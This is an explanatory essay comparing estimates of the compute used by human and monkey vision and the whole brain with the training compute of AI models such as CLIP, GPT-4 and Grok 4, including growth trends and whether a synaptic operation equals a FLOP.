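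A low estimate of the number of synapses used for vision starts from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a review of the anatomy, reports that the human cortex has 12 to 16 billion neurons. Roughly 30% of the cortex, or about 4 to 5 billion neurons, serves vision, though the share could be anywhere from 15% to 40%. With 1,000 synapses per neuron, and allowing for a share somewhat below 30%, that comes to 3e12 to 5e12 synapses.

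A much higher count comes from Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*. He assumes that 10% of the brain processes visual information and that each neuron has 10,000 synapses. Rounding the brain up to 1e11 neurons gives

1e11 neurons × 10% × 10,000 synapses = 1e14 synapses

Most of the gap comes from the number of synapses per neuron, which is ten times higher in Orhan's calculation. His number of neurons is only two or three times higher, but his 10 billion visual neurons would still be more than half of all the neurons in the cortex. They would be only about 10% of the brain's neurons because about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which is not part of the cortex.

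Measurements from monkeys fall between the two assumptions. *Multi-scale account of the network structure of macaque visual cortex*, which describes a model of the areas involved in a monkey's vision, cites two measured averages for V1, 2,300 and 5,600 synapses per neuron, and uses their mean of about 3,950. If human neurons are similar,

4.8e9 neurons × 3,950 synapses ≈ 2e13 synapses

This is probably too low for the visual cortex as a whole. In the monkey model, V1 has the fewest synapses per neuron of any area, because its neurons are packed closely together while the density of synapses is the same everywhere.

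We can check this using the volume of the tissue. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics in the human entorhinal* reports an average of 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre in a part of the human cortex involved in memory, and cites 0.49 for another area. Neither area is visual, but both measurements are from human tissue. Human V1 has a volume of about 11 cubic centimetres, or 1.1e13 cubic micrometres, so these densities imply

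1.1e13 × 0.41 ≈ 4.5e12 synapses

1.1e13 × 0.49 ≈ 5.4e12 synapses

V1 alone would then have about as many synapses as the low count gives for all of vision. At the monkey model's density of 0.83 synapses per cubic micrometre, V1 would have about 9e12 synapses.

The 5e12 synapses from this volume check are consistent with the monkey average of 3,950 per neuron if human V1 has about 1.3 billion neurons, which would give about 3,900 synapses each. A 1995 estimate put the number of neurons at only about 280 million, which would give about 18,000 each. Carlsmith suspects that this estimate is too low, perhaps by a factor of ten. More recent counts in chimpanzees, whose brains are much smaller than ours, range from 675 million to about 1.4 billion neurons in V1.

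So 2e13 is a reasonable central figure for vision, with 3e12 near the bottom of the plausible range and 1e14 near the top.

### The total over a lifetime

The lifetime total needs a firing rate and a length of time as well. The usual choices are one spike per second at each synapse and 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years:

3e12 synapses × 1 spike per second × 1e9 seconds = 3e21 synaptic operations

1e14 synapses × 1 spike per second × 1e9 seconds = 1e23 synaptic operations

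The central figure of 2e13 synapses gives 2e22.

The length of time has little effect on the total. Stopping at 18 years (5.7e8 seconds) would cut it by less than half, and leaving out sleep would cut it by about a third. The firing rate matters more. The estimate uses one spike per second, which is the top of Carlsmith's range for the whole brain. Using the bottom of that range, 0.1, would reduce the lifetime total to between 3e20 and 1e22. Lennie's energy-based figure of 0.16 suggests a total close to these lower values.

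Some forecasts use figures about 100 times higher for the same tissue. A forecaster can get there by assuming that every synapse handles 100 spikes per second, the rate that some older brain estimates mistook for the average. Alternatively, he can keep the average of one spike per second and count each synaptic operation as 100 FLOP, on the grounds that an artificial network does arithmetic on all its connections, including the inactive ones. Whether that factor of 100 is justified is a separate question, but it has a large effect on the totals:

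| Synapses serving vision | Where the number comes from | Lifetime synaptic operations | Lifetime total with the factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e12 | 1,000 synapses per neuron | 3e21 | 3e23 |
| 2e13 | Measurements from monkey V1 | 2e22 | 2e24 |
| 1e14 | Orhan's 10,000 synapses per neuron | 1e23 | 1e25 |

The last row's figure of 1e25 for vision is hard to defend, because forecasts that use the same factor of 100 give 1e25 for the whole human brain (1e16 operations per second over 1e9 seconds). That rate assumes the brain has 1e14 to 2e14 synapses, so combining it with Orhan's count would assign at least half of the brain's synapses to vision.

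The same whole-brain total leads to an estimate for the owl monkey, a small primate with eyes almost as large as a person's. Its brain has about 1% of the capacity of a human brain and matures about ten times faster, and the visual cortex makes up about 10% of it. Its visual cortex therefore performs

1e25 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1e21 operations

by the time the monkey matures. This is a rough scaling from the human figure, so any error in the human total carries over to the monkey. For a person, only the last ratio applies:

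1e25 × 1/10 = 1e24 operations

The 1,000-fold difference comes from a brain with 100 times the capacity and ten times as long to learn. Without the factor of 100 for capacity, the human figure would be 1e22 synaptic operations, about half the estimate from monkey synapse counts.

### What do programs that see suggest?

The functional method estimates the brain's computation by taking the amount used by a program that does the same job as one brain region and scaling it up to the whole brain. Moravec's retina estimate is an early example. Carlsmith applies the method to newer models of the retina and to programs that label photographs.

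#### The retina

Moravec's figure of 1e9 instructions per second for the retina covers only the detection of edges and movement. The retina can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash of light did not come, and adjust to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day.

Newer models learn to predict the firing of the retina's output neurons, called ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Stephen Baccus, a neurobiologist at Stanford, and his colleagues built a convolutional network that predicts how these cells respond to natural scenes. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020) works out its cost. The network looks at a patch of 50 × 50 pixels over 40 time steps, and each prediction covers 10 milliseconds:

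Layer 1: (40 × 15 × 15 × 2 + 1) × 36 × 36 × 8 ≈ 1.87e8 FLOP

Layer 2: (8 × 11 × 11 × 2 + 1) × 26 × 26 × 8 ≈ 1.05e7 FLOP

Layer 3: 8 × 26 × 26 × 2 ≈ 1.1e4 FLOP

Each unit in layer 1 multiplies and adds 15 × 15 pixels at 40 time steps, then applies a threshold. The layer has eight channels of 36 × 36 units. The three layers together use 1.97e8 FLOP per 10 milliseconds, or about 2e10 FLOP/s.

That figure is for predicting a single ganglion cell, but cells can share the first two layers. Predicting 2,500 cells at once would take 2.24e10 FLOP/s, only slightly more than predicting one, which is about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell. Multiplying by the retina's million ganglion cells gives 1e13 FLOP/s. If only 5 to 15 cells shared the layers, the number a typical experiment records, each cell would take about 2e9 FLOP/s and the whole retina 2e15. Carlsmith uses the figure for 2,500 cells but says he has no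 clear way to choose.

Batty and colleagues (2017) used a recurrent network, which takes its own previous state as an input, to predict the responses of ganglion cells in the primate retina. The network uses about 1e5 FLOP per 0.83-millisecond step, or roughly 1e8 FLOP/s. Running one such network for every ganglion cell in the retina would take about 1e14 FLOP/s.

To get from a retina to a brain, a forecaster has to choose what to scale by:

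| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's 1e9 per second | From the convolutional network's 1e13 | From the recurrent network's 1e14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 times | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 times | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 times | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |
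| Energy use | 4e3 times | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |

Even the retina's weight is disputed. Moravec used 0.02 grams, while Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who has studied the energy used by nerve cells, estimated 0.4 grams. An earlier account of the same comparison, on the website of the arts festival Ars Electronica, also puts the retina at a billion computations per second, but it puts the whole brain at only ten trillion (1e13), a tenth of Moravec's 1998 figure. The whole difference comes from the factor used to scale up from retina to brain.

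Moravec preferred mass and volume to the number of neurons, because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the brain emulation estimates, preferred to count neurons, since the two tissues have different structures.

It is also unclear whether a piece of cortex needs more computation than an equal piece of retina. When Carlsmith asked Baccus whether neurons in the two places would need similar amounts of compute, Baccus said "maybe". A neuron in the cortex can have tens of thousands of inputs, and signals run back and forth between cortical regions, whereas they mostly run one way through the retina. The cortex probably also changes more as it learns. But Moravec argued that because vision is so important to survival, evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue.

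The network models give estimates 10,000 to 100,000 times higher than Moravec's, but this doesn't mean he left out that much of the retina's work. The models have to reproduce the firing of individual cells, which may be harder than extracting the useful information from an image. Their size also reflects design choices that nobody has shown to be necessary. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Baccus expected a fairly small network to be enough, with about one unit or fewer per retinal cell.

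The models are also incomplete. Baccus's group had not yet tested whether their model reproduced the correlations between cells, and they had barely tested it in dim light. A model can also score well on average but fail in an important way. Baccus pointed out that a model that missed a tiger in the bushes might lose very little accuracy by the usual measure.

Carlsmith considers the retina models only weak evidence for a brain estimate above his main range. He considers it significant that a program that can label whole colour photographs uses about half as much computation as the convolutional model does on its small black-and-white patch.

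#### The visual cortex

The program he has in mind is EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier designed to use few FLOP. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and the right category is among its top five guesses about 95% of the time. A person who took a similar test scored 94.9%. The network uses about 1e9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed would take 1e10 FLOP/s.

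To scale this up, we need to know how much of the brain does the same job, and no region does only that. In mice, neurons in V1 also respond to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze. Of 307 neurons that researchers recorded in monkey V1, only about half had more than 15% of their variation explained by the picture the monkey was looking at. In that half, the picture explained about 28% on average, and networks that label images could account for about half of this. Multiplying the three numbers gives a very rough idea of how much of V1's activity these networks capture:

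0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 7%

Carlsmith chooses a wide range instead. At one extreme, labelling images takes 10% of the visual cortex, and at the other, only 1% of V1. He guesses that the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons and that V1 has 0.3% to 3%. Dividing the program's cost by the largest and smallest of these shares gives

1e10 ÷ (10% × 10%) = 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain

1e10 ÷ (1% × 0.3%) ≈ 3e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain

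These figures depend on the assumption that EfficientNet-B2 labels images as well as a person does, which is doubtful. The eye sends the brain about a million signals, compared with the 150,000 numbers in the network's input, and Carlsmith suggests that this might require ten times as much computation. BiT-L, a classifier that is more accurate on unusual photographs but still makes mistakes on them, uses about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. A hundredfold increase would raise the range to between 1e14 and 3e16 FLOP/s, which is within the 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith gets from counting synapses and neurons.

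That agreement is weak evidence, because the share of the visual cortex is a guess and may not be a meaningful number. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020), the vision scientist Kate Storrs describes naming the main object in a picture as a tiny part of what the visual system does. People see a space that they can move through, full of objects with materials, positions and possible uses, and she suspects that the brain works all this out before it recognises the objects. A program that did the same would probably need to be more powerful than one that only names objects. But she also thought it possible to estimate the computation that matters in V1 to within a couple of orders of magnitude.

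#### Scaling up from V1

*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the functional method in a simpler way. It matches all of V1 with CoAtNet-7, an image classifier that takes 2.6e12 FLOP to label one picture. The post leaves out V2 to V5 to keep the estimate conservative and to exclude abilities that the program clearly lacks. It then scales by the number of neurons:

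86e9 neurons in the brain ÷ 280e6 neurons in V1 ≈ 307

307 × 2.6e12 FLOP × 10 images per second ≈ 8e15 FLOP/s

The arithmetic is right. The post does the same for training, using the 2e23 FLOP that it gives for CoAtNet-7's training run and a childhood of 18 years, and reports 5e16 FLOP/s. Here its own inputs give about twice as much:

307 × 2e23 FLOP ÷ 5.7e8 seconds ≈ 1.1e17 FLOP/s

A factor of two is small compared with the effect of the other choices. If V1 has ten times as many neurons, which Carlsmith thinks is possible, the estimate for running the program falls from 8e15 to 8e14 FLOP/s. But the result depends mainly on the choice of classifier. CoAtNet-7 and EfficientNet-B2 both label photographs, but CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as much computation per image. The same calculation with EfficientNet-B2 gives only 3e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

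The post gives a different reason to doubt its estimate, which assumed that a program already did the job of a whole brain region. The visual cortex does much more than recognise still images of 512 × 512 pixels. Such an image has about a quarter of a million pixels, while the eye has about 120 million rods, the cells that detect dim light. The brain also has to combine the blurred fragments it receives as the eyes jump from point to point, build something like a three-dimensional model of the scene, and track objects as they move or disappear from view. Some of this may happen outside V1, but no program at the time came close to doing all of it as well as a person. The post's author realised this after collecting most of the numbers, concluded that the assumption was wrong, and considered not publishing the estimate.

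## How much compute do AI training runs use?

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5e26 FLOP, roughly a billion times as much as AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of neural networks in 2012. Most figures for training compute come from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models. Few developers publish the total for their largest models, so Epoch AI estimates it from other information they disclose.

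### Estimates from parameters and data

When a developer reports the size of a network and the amount of training data, Epoch AI counts the operations. It prefers this method because it needs fewer assumptions than the alternatives. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, goes layer by layer through the original transformer, from the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. A forward pass takes about 3.1e8 FLOP per token, and the backward pass brings that to three times as much. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each:

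3.1e8 × 3 × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 7e18 FLOP

The 6ND rule gives 9.5e18 FLOP for the same model, which has 2.1e8 parameters. This is about a third too high because roughly 6.2e7 of those parameters only store a list of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. Looking these numbers up takes almost no arithmetic. Without these parameters, the rule gives 6.7e18 FLOP.

For large models, such tables are usually a small share of the parameters, and the rule works well. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

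6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

Meta's own paper gives the same total.

### Estimates from chips and time

The hardware method, used earlier for the fruit network, multiplies four numbers:

Training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Chips do less arithmetic than their peak speed allows because they spend some time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation, the share of peak speed used for the training arithmetic, is typically 30% to 50% in large runs.

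OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one version of its picture-generating model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, meaning 2,500 days of work for a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 30%:

2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25e14 FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1e21 FLOP

It also relies on a guess that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers, because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. The format can affect the estimate more than utilisation does. For MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers didn't report the format, the assumed format could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

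### One model, both methods

NVIDIA published nearly everything needed to apply both methods to Nemotron-4 340B, a language model from June 2024. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, lists 340 billion parameters and 9 trillion training tokens:

6 × 3.4e11 × 9e12 ≈ 1.84e25 FLOP

On the hardware side, NVIDIA used up to 6,144 H100 chips with a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP/s each, and reported a utilisation of 41% to 42%. At 41%, the whole cluster performs

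6,144 × 9.89e14 × 0.41 ≈ 2.5e18 FLOP/s, or about 2.15e23 FLOP per day

NVIDIA didn't report how long the run took, so the hardware method can't produce a total of its own. But we can work backwards to the length of run that the operation count implies:

1.84e25 ÷ 2.15e23 ≈ 85 days

Twelve weeks is a plausible length for a run of this size, and the run probably took a bit longer if NVIDIA used fewer chips for part of it. A result of four days or four years would have meant that one of the published numbers was wrong. This check is weaker than comparing two independent totals, because runs of 60 and 120 days are both plausible but would give 1.3e25 and 2.6e25 FLOP, respectively.

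### When developers disclose little

Some developers don't release the model's size or hardware details. Epoch AI notes that others mention only "months" of training or "trillions" of data points. People estimating training compute then have to use leaks, remarks about cost, or the model's test scores. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's comments suggested that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI inferred from this that training used between 1.1e25 and 1e26 FLOP.

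To estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, Epoch AI uses models whose compute it already knows to fit a curve for each benchmark, relating scores to training compute. It then uses each curve to convert the model's score into a compute estimate and takes the median. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error it lists is for DeepSeek-V2, estimated at 4.6e24 FLOP when the true figure was 1e24.

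Figures obtained in this way aren't evidence that more compute produces better models, because they are calculated on the assumption that it does. Epoch AI advises excluding them from any study of that relationship. The method also doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which score higher partly because they do more computation while answering. Epoch AI lists o1 and o3 as probably above 1e25 FLOP and gives no figure for either.

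Each record in the database has a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval around the estimate. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is "Speculative" because the details of its training come from second-hand reports that OpenAI has not confirmed. Taken literally, that label means an interval from 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's calculation for GPT-4 has a much narrower 90% interval, from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP, around an estimate of 2.1e25.

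Even estimates labeled "Confident" can change. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3 was trained with 4.6e26 FLOP on 100,000 chips. A later version of its data lists 3.5e26 FLOP and 80,000 chips.

There appear to be no public estimates of training compute for the leading models of 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, more than a year after the model's release. Larger runs may well have taken place since its release. Outsiders have guessed at the parameter counts of some newer models from the memory of the chips that might run them, but they can't calculate training compute without the number of training tokens.

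### Correcting the figure for CLIP

CLIP is an OpenAI model from 2021 that learned to match 400 million images with their captions. It often serves as the artificial counterpart of a visual cortex, and one figure for its training compute is 1e21 FLOP, the same as the estimate for the owl monkey's visual cortex in the previous section. The calculation behind it is

1e11 FLOP per image × 4e8 images × 32 passes through the data ≈ 1.3e21 FLOP

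This calculation seems to leave out the backward pass. If a forward pass takes 1e11 FLOP, the total should be three times as large, or 3.8e21 FLOP. But the calculation also uses 1e11 as the number of connections in the network. At six FLOP per connection, the total would be 7.7e21 FLOP.

A range of 4e21 to 8e21 is therefore more reasonable, though it still omits the part of CLIP that processes the captions. On these figures, CLIP used several times the compute estimated for the monkey's visual cortex.

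### Models and brains on one scale

Carlsmith's range for the brain, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, gives a lifetime total of 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP over 1e9 seconds. The middle of the range, 1e15 FLOP/s, gives 1e24 FLOP. The table lists these totals and the training runs in order of compute. Most of the model figures come from Epoch AI. The CLIP range is the corrected one given above, and the CoAtNet-7 figure comes from the LessWrong post on image recognition.

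| Compute (FLOP) | System | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7e17 | AlexNet (2012) | Vision |
| 4e21 to 8e21 | CLIP (2021) | Vision |
| **1e22** | **Brain over 1e9 seconds, bottom of range** | |
| 5.8e22 | ViT-G/14 (2021) | Vision |
| 2e23 | CoAtNet-7 (2021) | Vision |
| 3.1e23 | GPT-3 (2020) | Language |
| **1e24** | **Brain over 1e9 seconds, middle of range** | |
| 2.5e24 | PaLM (2022) | Language |
| Above 1e25, no exact figure | Veo 3 (2025) | Video generation |
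| 2.1e25 | GPT-4 (2023) | Language and images |
| 3.8e25 | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Language |
| **1e26** | **Brain over 1e9 seconds, top of range** | |
| 3.5e26 | Grok 3 (2025) | Language and images |
| 5.0e26 | Grok 4 (2025) | Mainly language |

The figure for CoAtNet-7 is less certain than most of the others. The network uses 2.6e12 FLOP per forward pass, so a total of 2e23 FLOP implies that it processed about 26 billion images, counting repeats, which is twice as many as CLIP did.

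It is hard to find a recent vision model to compare with these classifiers. The largest models that produce pictures now make video. Epoch AI infers that Google's Veo 3 took more than 1e25 FLOP, because Meta's Movie Gen took slightly less than that, and the first Sora and Veo 2 produced better video and came from developers with more computing power. Epoch AI found no generator of still images above 1e25 FLOP. Many of the largest models that can interpret images are general ones such as Grok 3, and there is no separate figure for the compute used to train their vision.

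Game-playing programs were the first to pass the bottom of the brain's range by a wide margin. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, each used more than 1e23 FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. Among language models, RoBERTa Large fell just short of 1e22 in 2019, and GPT-3 used about 30 times that amount a year later. Megatron-Turing NLG almost reached the middle of the range in 2021, at 8.6e23, and PaLM passed it in April 2022. Grok 3 passed the top in February 2025, and would still be above 1e26 if Epoch AI's estimate were three times too high.

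For vision alone, the comparison between brains and AI models depends on how many FLOP a synaptic operation counts as. The central estimate for human vision over a lifetime is 2e22 synaptic operations. At one FLOP per operation, ViT-G/14 had used almost three times as much compute in training by 2021. At 100 FLOP per operation, the human total is 2e24 FLOP, ten times the training compute of CoAtNet-7.

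None of these crossings shows that a model had enough training to match a person, because Carlsmith's range is for the compute needed to run a program as capable as the brain, not to train one.

### How fast the totals grow

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, the time needed to cross Carlsmith's whole range, a factor of 10,000, is

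log(10,000) ÷ log(5) ≈ 5.7 years

It would take 6.6 years with fourfold annual growth and 5.1 years with sixfold. The figures for individual models fit these rates reasonably well. Grok 4 came a little over five years after GPT-3 and used about 1,600 times as much compute, which is growth by a factor of about 4.2 a year.

With growth this fast, a tenfold error in the estimate of either the brain's lifetime computation or a model's training compute changes the estimated date when training runs reached the brain's total by less than a year and a half. Two people whose estimates for the brain differed by a factor of 10,000 would disagree about that date by less than six years, as long as the growth continued.

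Earlier measurements gave different rates. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) used data on 123 milestone systems and found a doubling time of about six months, which is fourfold growth a year. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, an older OpenAI analysis with about a tenth as much data had found a doubling time of 3.4 months. That would be more than elevenfold growth a year.

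More chips account for only part of the increase. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 chips and xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000, or 20 times as many. The remaining factor of about 80 must come from faster chips, longer runs and changes in utilisation. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the progress in scaling since 2018 to longer training times. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, and Epoch AI expects that growth in training compute could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

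### What a training total leaves out

Epoch AI defines training compute as the FLOP required to train the final version of a system. Before that run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic data (training text or images produced by other models), and trains models that it never releases. Some runs fail. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, cites Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who says developers run so many experiments because they want to be sure their algorithms are right before committing to a long and expensive run.

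*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%.

If these shares also applied to FLOP, the full total would be roughly four to ten times the published one. The real difference is probably smaller because, as Denain and Wu point out, experiments leave chips idle more often and so get fewer FLOP for the same money. Much of the research also benefits later models, so it would be wrong to count all of it toward one model.

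A company can also save compute by training its model on the outputs of a competitor's model. Anthropic reported that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. The training compute total for a MiniMax model trained on such data would not include the compute Anthropic used to train Claude.

The published totals also have smaller inconsistencies in what they include. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, in a separate column, but Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes the same data and defines the total as pretraining plus fine-tuning. Both count every FLOP equally, whether it uses 8-bit or 32-bit numbers. This affects the comparison with the brain because Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough for a synaptic operation.

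The total also leaves out the computation a model does after training, including the long chains of reasoning that newer models write before they answer. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8.1e11 FLOP per token it produces, or 8.1e15 for an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning. It could give nearly five billion such answers before using as much compute as its training did. A brain's lifetime compute, by contrast, includes the computation from every second, whether the person is learning or using what they already know.

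## Is a synaptic operation equivalent to a floating-point operation?

A synaptic operation is not equivalent to a FLOP. A synapse operates only when a spike arrives, works at low precision, and stores its own weight, whereas a chip usually does every multiplication in a layer, works at higher precision, and has to fetch the weights from memory. Correcting for some differences lowers the number of FLOPs assigned to a synaptic operation, and correcting for others raises it, so the figure can be less than 0.1 or more than 100 depending on which corrections a forecaster makes.

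### Sparse and dense operations

The factor of 100 that appeared in the totals for vision comes from Jacob Cannell, who has written several long comparisons of brains and AI hardware. He estimates that the brain performs about 1e14 synaptic operations per second, because it has on the order of 1e14 synapses and each receives about one spike per second. But a synapse can handle up to about 100 spikes per second. An artificial network that kept up with this maximum would have to update 100 times a second, and a dense network uses every connection at every update:

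1e14 connections × 100 updates per second = 1e16 operations per second

If a neuron has 1,000 inputs that each fire once a second, about ten of them fire in any 10-millisecond period. A program that responds only to spikes adds up about ten weights. A dense program gets the same sum by multiplying all 1,000 inputs by their weights, even though about 990 of the inputs are zero. The factor of 100 is therefore the extra computation needed to run a brain-like network on hardware that can't skip zeros.

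The factor also depends on the length of the time step. It would be 1,000 with one-millisecond steps and 10 with 100-millisecond steps. With 10-millisecond steps and Lennie's energy-based firing rate of 0.16 spikes per second, it would be about 600. Cannell doesn't always apply the factor. In an earlier article, *Brain Efficiency*, he put the brain at 1e14 to 1e15 multiply-and-add operations per second, 10 to 100 times below his dense figure.

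Any correction for sparsity should reflect how much sparser the brain is than the AI model, because the model's total also includes useless multiplications. Many networks set negative results to zero, and the next layer still multiplies by those zeros. If 1% of the brain's inputs are active at a time and half of the model's units are, the correction factor is 50. It would be close to 100 only if almost all of the model's multiplications were useful.

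The other reason is storage. A dense network that performs 1e14 operations per second at 100 updates per second has only 1e12 connections in which to store what it has learned, 100 times fewer than the brain. The better figure for the brain is 1e16 if a network's abilities depend mainly on its number of connections, and 1e14 if they depend on the arithmetic it does. Mixture-of-experts models raise the same problem, and their training compute is usually calculated from the active parameters alone. A forecaster who counts the brain's silent synapses but leaves out a model's inactive parameters treats the brain and the model differently.

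So any factor from 1 to 100 is defensible, but multiplying it by the 100 FLOP per synaptic operation at the top of Carlsmith's range would count some computation twice. The 100 FLOP includes an allowance for the way a synapse's response builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and a network that updates every connection at every step already uses some computation for this.

### Precision and noise

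Lower precision makes a synaptic operation worth less than a FLOP. Large training runs have mostly used 16-bit numbers, while Carlsmith guesses that a synaptic operation uses 8 bits. The work done by an ordinary multiplication circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit multiplication takes about a quarter as much work as a 16-bit one and a sixteenth as much as a 32-bit one. The gap in precision is shrinking as developers move to 8-bit training.

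Noise also lowers the estimate, because synapses often fail to respond to a spike. If a synapse responds to only one spike in four, three quarters of its counted operations transmit no signal. The correction would be smaller if the brain makes use of this randomness.

Cannell also uses noise to estimate the least energy that a synapse could need. A synapse represents a number by the quantity of charge that crosses a membrane, and each carrier of that charge has some chance of being in the wrong place. The precision is the logarithm of the number of carriers, N, minus the entropy of the noise:

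bits ≈ log₂N − ½ log₂(2πe × N × p(1 − p))

Here p is the chance of an error for each carrier. Cannell puts it at 0.06 or more at the brain's low voltages. With p = 0.06, the number multiplying N inside the second logarithm is very close to 1, which leaves

bits ≈ ½ log₂N

Eight bits then require 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) carriers, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts each, one operation uses 1.6e-15 joules, so 1e14 to 1e15 operations per second use roughly 0.2 to 2 watts. He estimates that sending signals along the brain's wiring uses about another watt. Since the whole brain runs on only 10 to 20 watts, he concludes that it is probably within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a machine of its size.

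If Cannell is right, computers that match the brain will have little room to become more energy-efficient, at least without exotic hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had estimated that the brain uses about a million times the minimum energy its computation requires. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, calls Cannell's analysis of energy flawed. Jess Riedel, the physicist whom Carlsmith consulted, also thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the theoretical minimum. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, he gives the example of the nerves that tell a leg to kick, which use far more energy than the few bits in the message require, partly because a nerve has many moving parts and needs redundancy.

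Under the formula, each extra bit takes four times as many carriers, so the result depends heavily on the assumption of 8 bits. At 5 bits, close to what Bartol and colleagues measured, a synapse would need only about 1,000 carriers. If it used 100,000 for that precision, it would be using about 100 times the minimum. Cannell replies that synapses vary, that the most precise ones account for most of the energy, and that a stored weight needs about 8 bits to accumulate many small changes as the brain learns. This makes 8 bits plausible for some synapses, but it doesn't establish that the brain gets the benefit of an 8-bit multiplication each time a spike arrives.

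The calculation is more convincing as an upper bound. Even if synapses used all of a 10-watt power budget, they could perform only about 6e15 operations of this kind per second. This is evidence against very high estimates of the brain's computation, provided synapses work at 8 bits.

### Shared weights

Weight sharing helps vision networks learn, but it saves no arithmetic when they process a picture. In the first layer of the retina model from Baccus's group, each channel applies one filter at 36 × 36 = 1,296 positions, which takes as many multiplications as if every position had its own weights. But during training, an edge anywhere in the picture adjusts the shared filter, and the network can then detect similar edges everywhere.

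In the visual cortex, each synapse has to learn from what appears in its own part of the scene, although eye movements help by bringing the same object to many positions. Cannell considers weight sharing an artificial advantage and is therefore more impressed that the brain can learn without it.

A FLOP spent on training a vision network may therefore achieve more learning than a synaptic operation. In the retina model's first layer, the gain in examples per weight is at most 1,296-fold and probably much smaller, because neighbouring patches of a picture tend to look alike and add little new information.

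### Where the weights are kept

A synapse is both where the brain stores a weight and where it uses it. A GPU, the kind of chip on which most AI models train, keeps most of its weights in separate memory and moves them to the circuits that do arithmetic. Cannell estimated what this would cost for a network with as much storage as the brain, about 1e15 bits. Moving one bit by one nanometre takes roughly 1e-19 joules, and the memory is about 3 centimetres (3e7 nanometres) away:

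1e15 bits × 1e-19 joules × 3e7 nanometres = 3,000 joules per update

At 100 updates per second, the chips would use 300 kilowatts just to read the weights. The brain leaves its weights in place and sends only the neurons' outputs. Cannell estimates that the outputs contain about 10,000 times less data than the weights.

Memory also determines how many chips the network needs. A modern GPU can perform roughly as many low-precision operations per second as Cannell estimates the brain does. But the weights take up 1e15 bits, or 125 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding them would take about 1,600 H100s. Cannell gives a rounder figure of 1,000 GPUs. Such a cluster could run about 1,000 copies of the network at once, because each chip can use a weight for many copies before fetching the next one.

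In training, too, a chip applies each weight to a whole batch of examples, which limits the time it spends waiting for data. Slow memory makes a training run longer and more expensive without adding to its FLOP.

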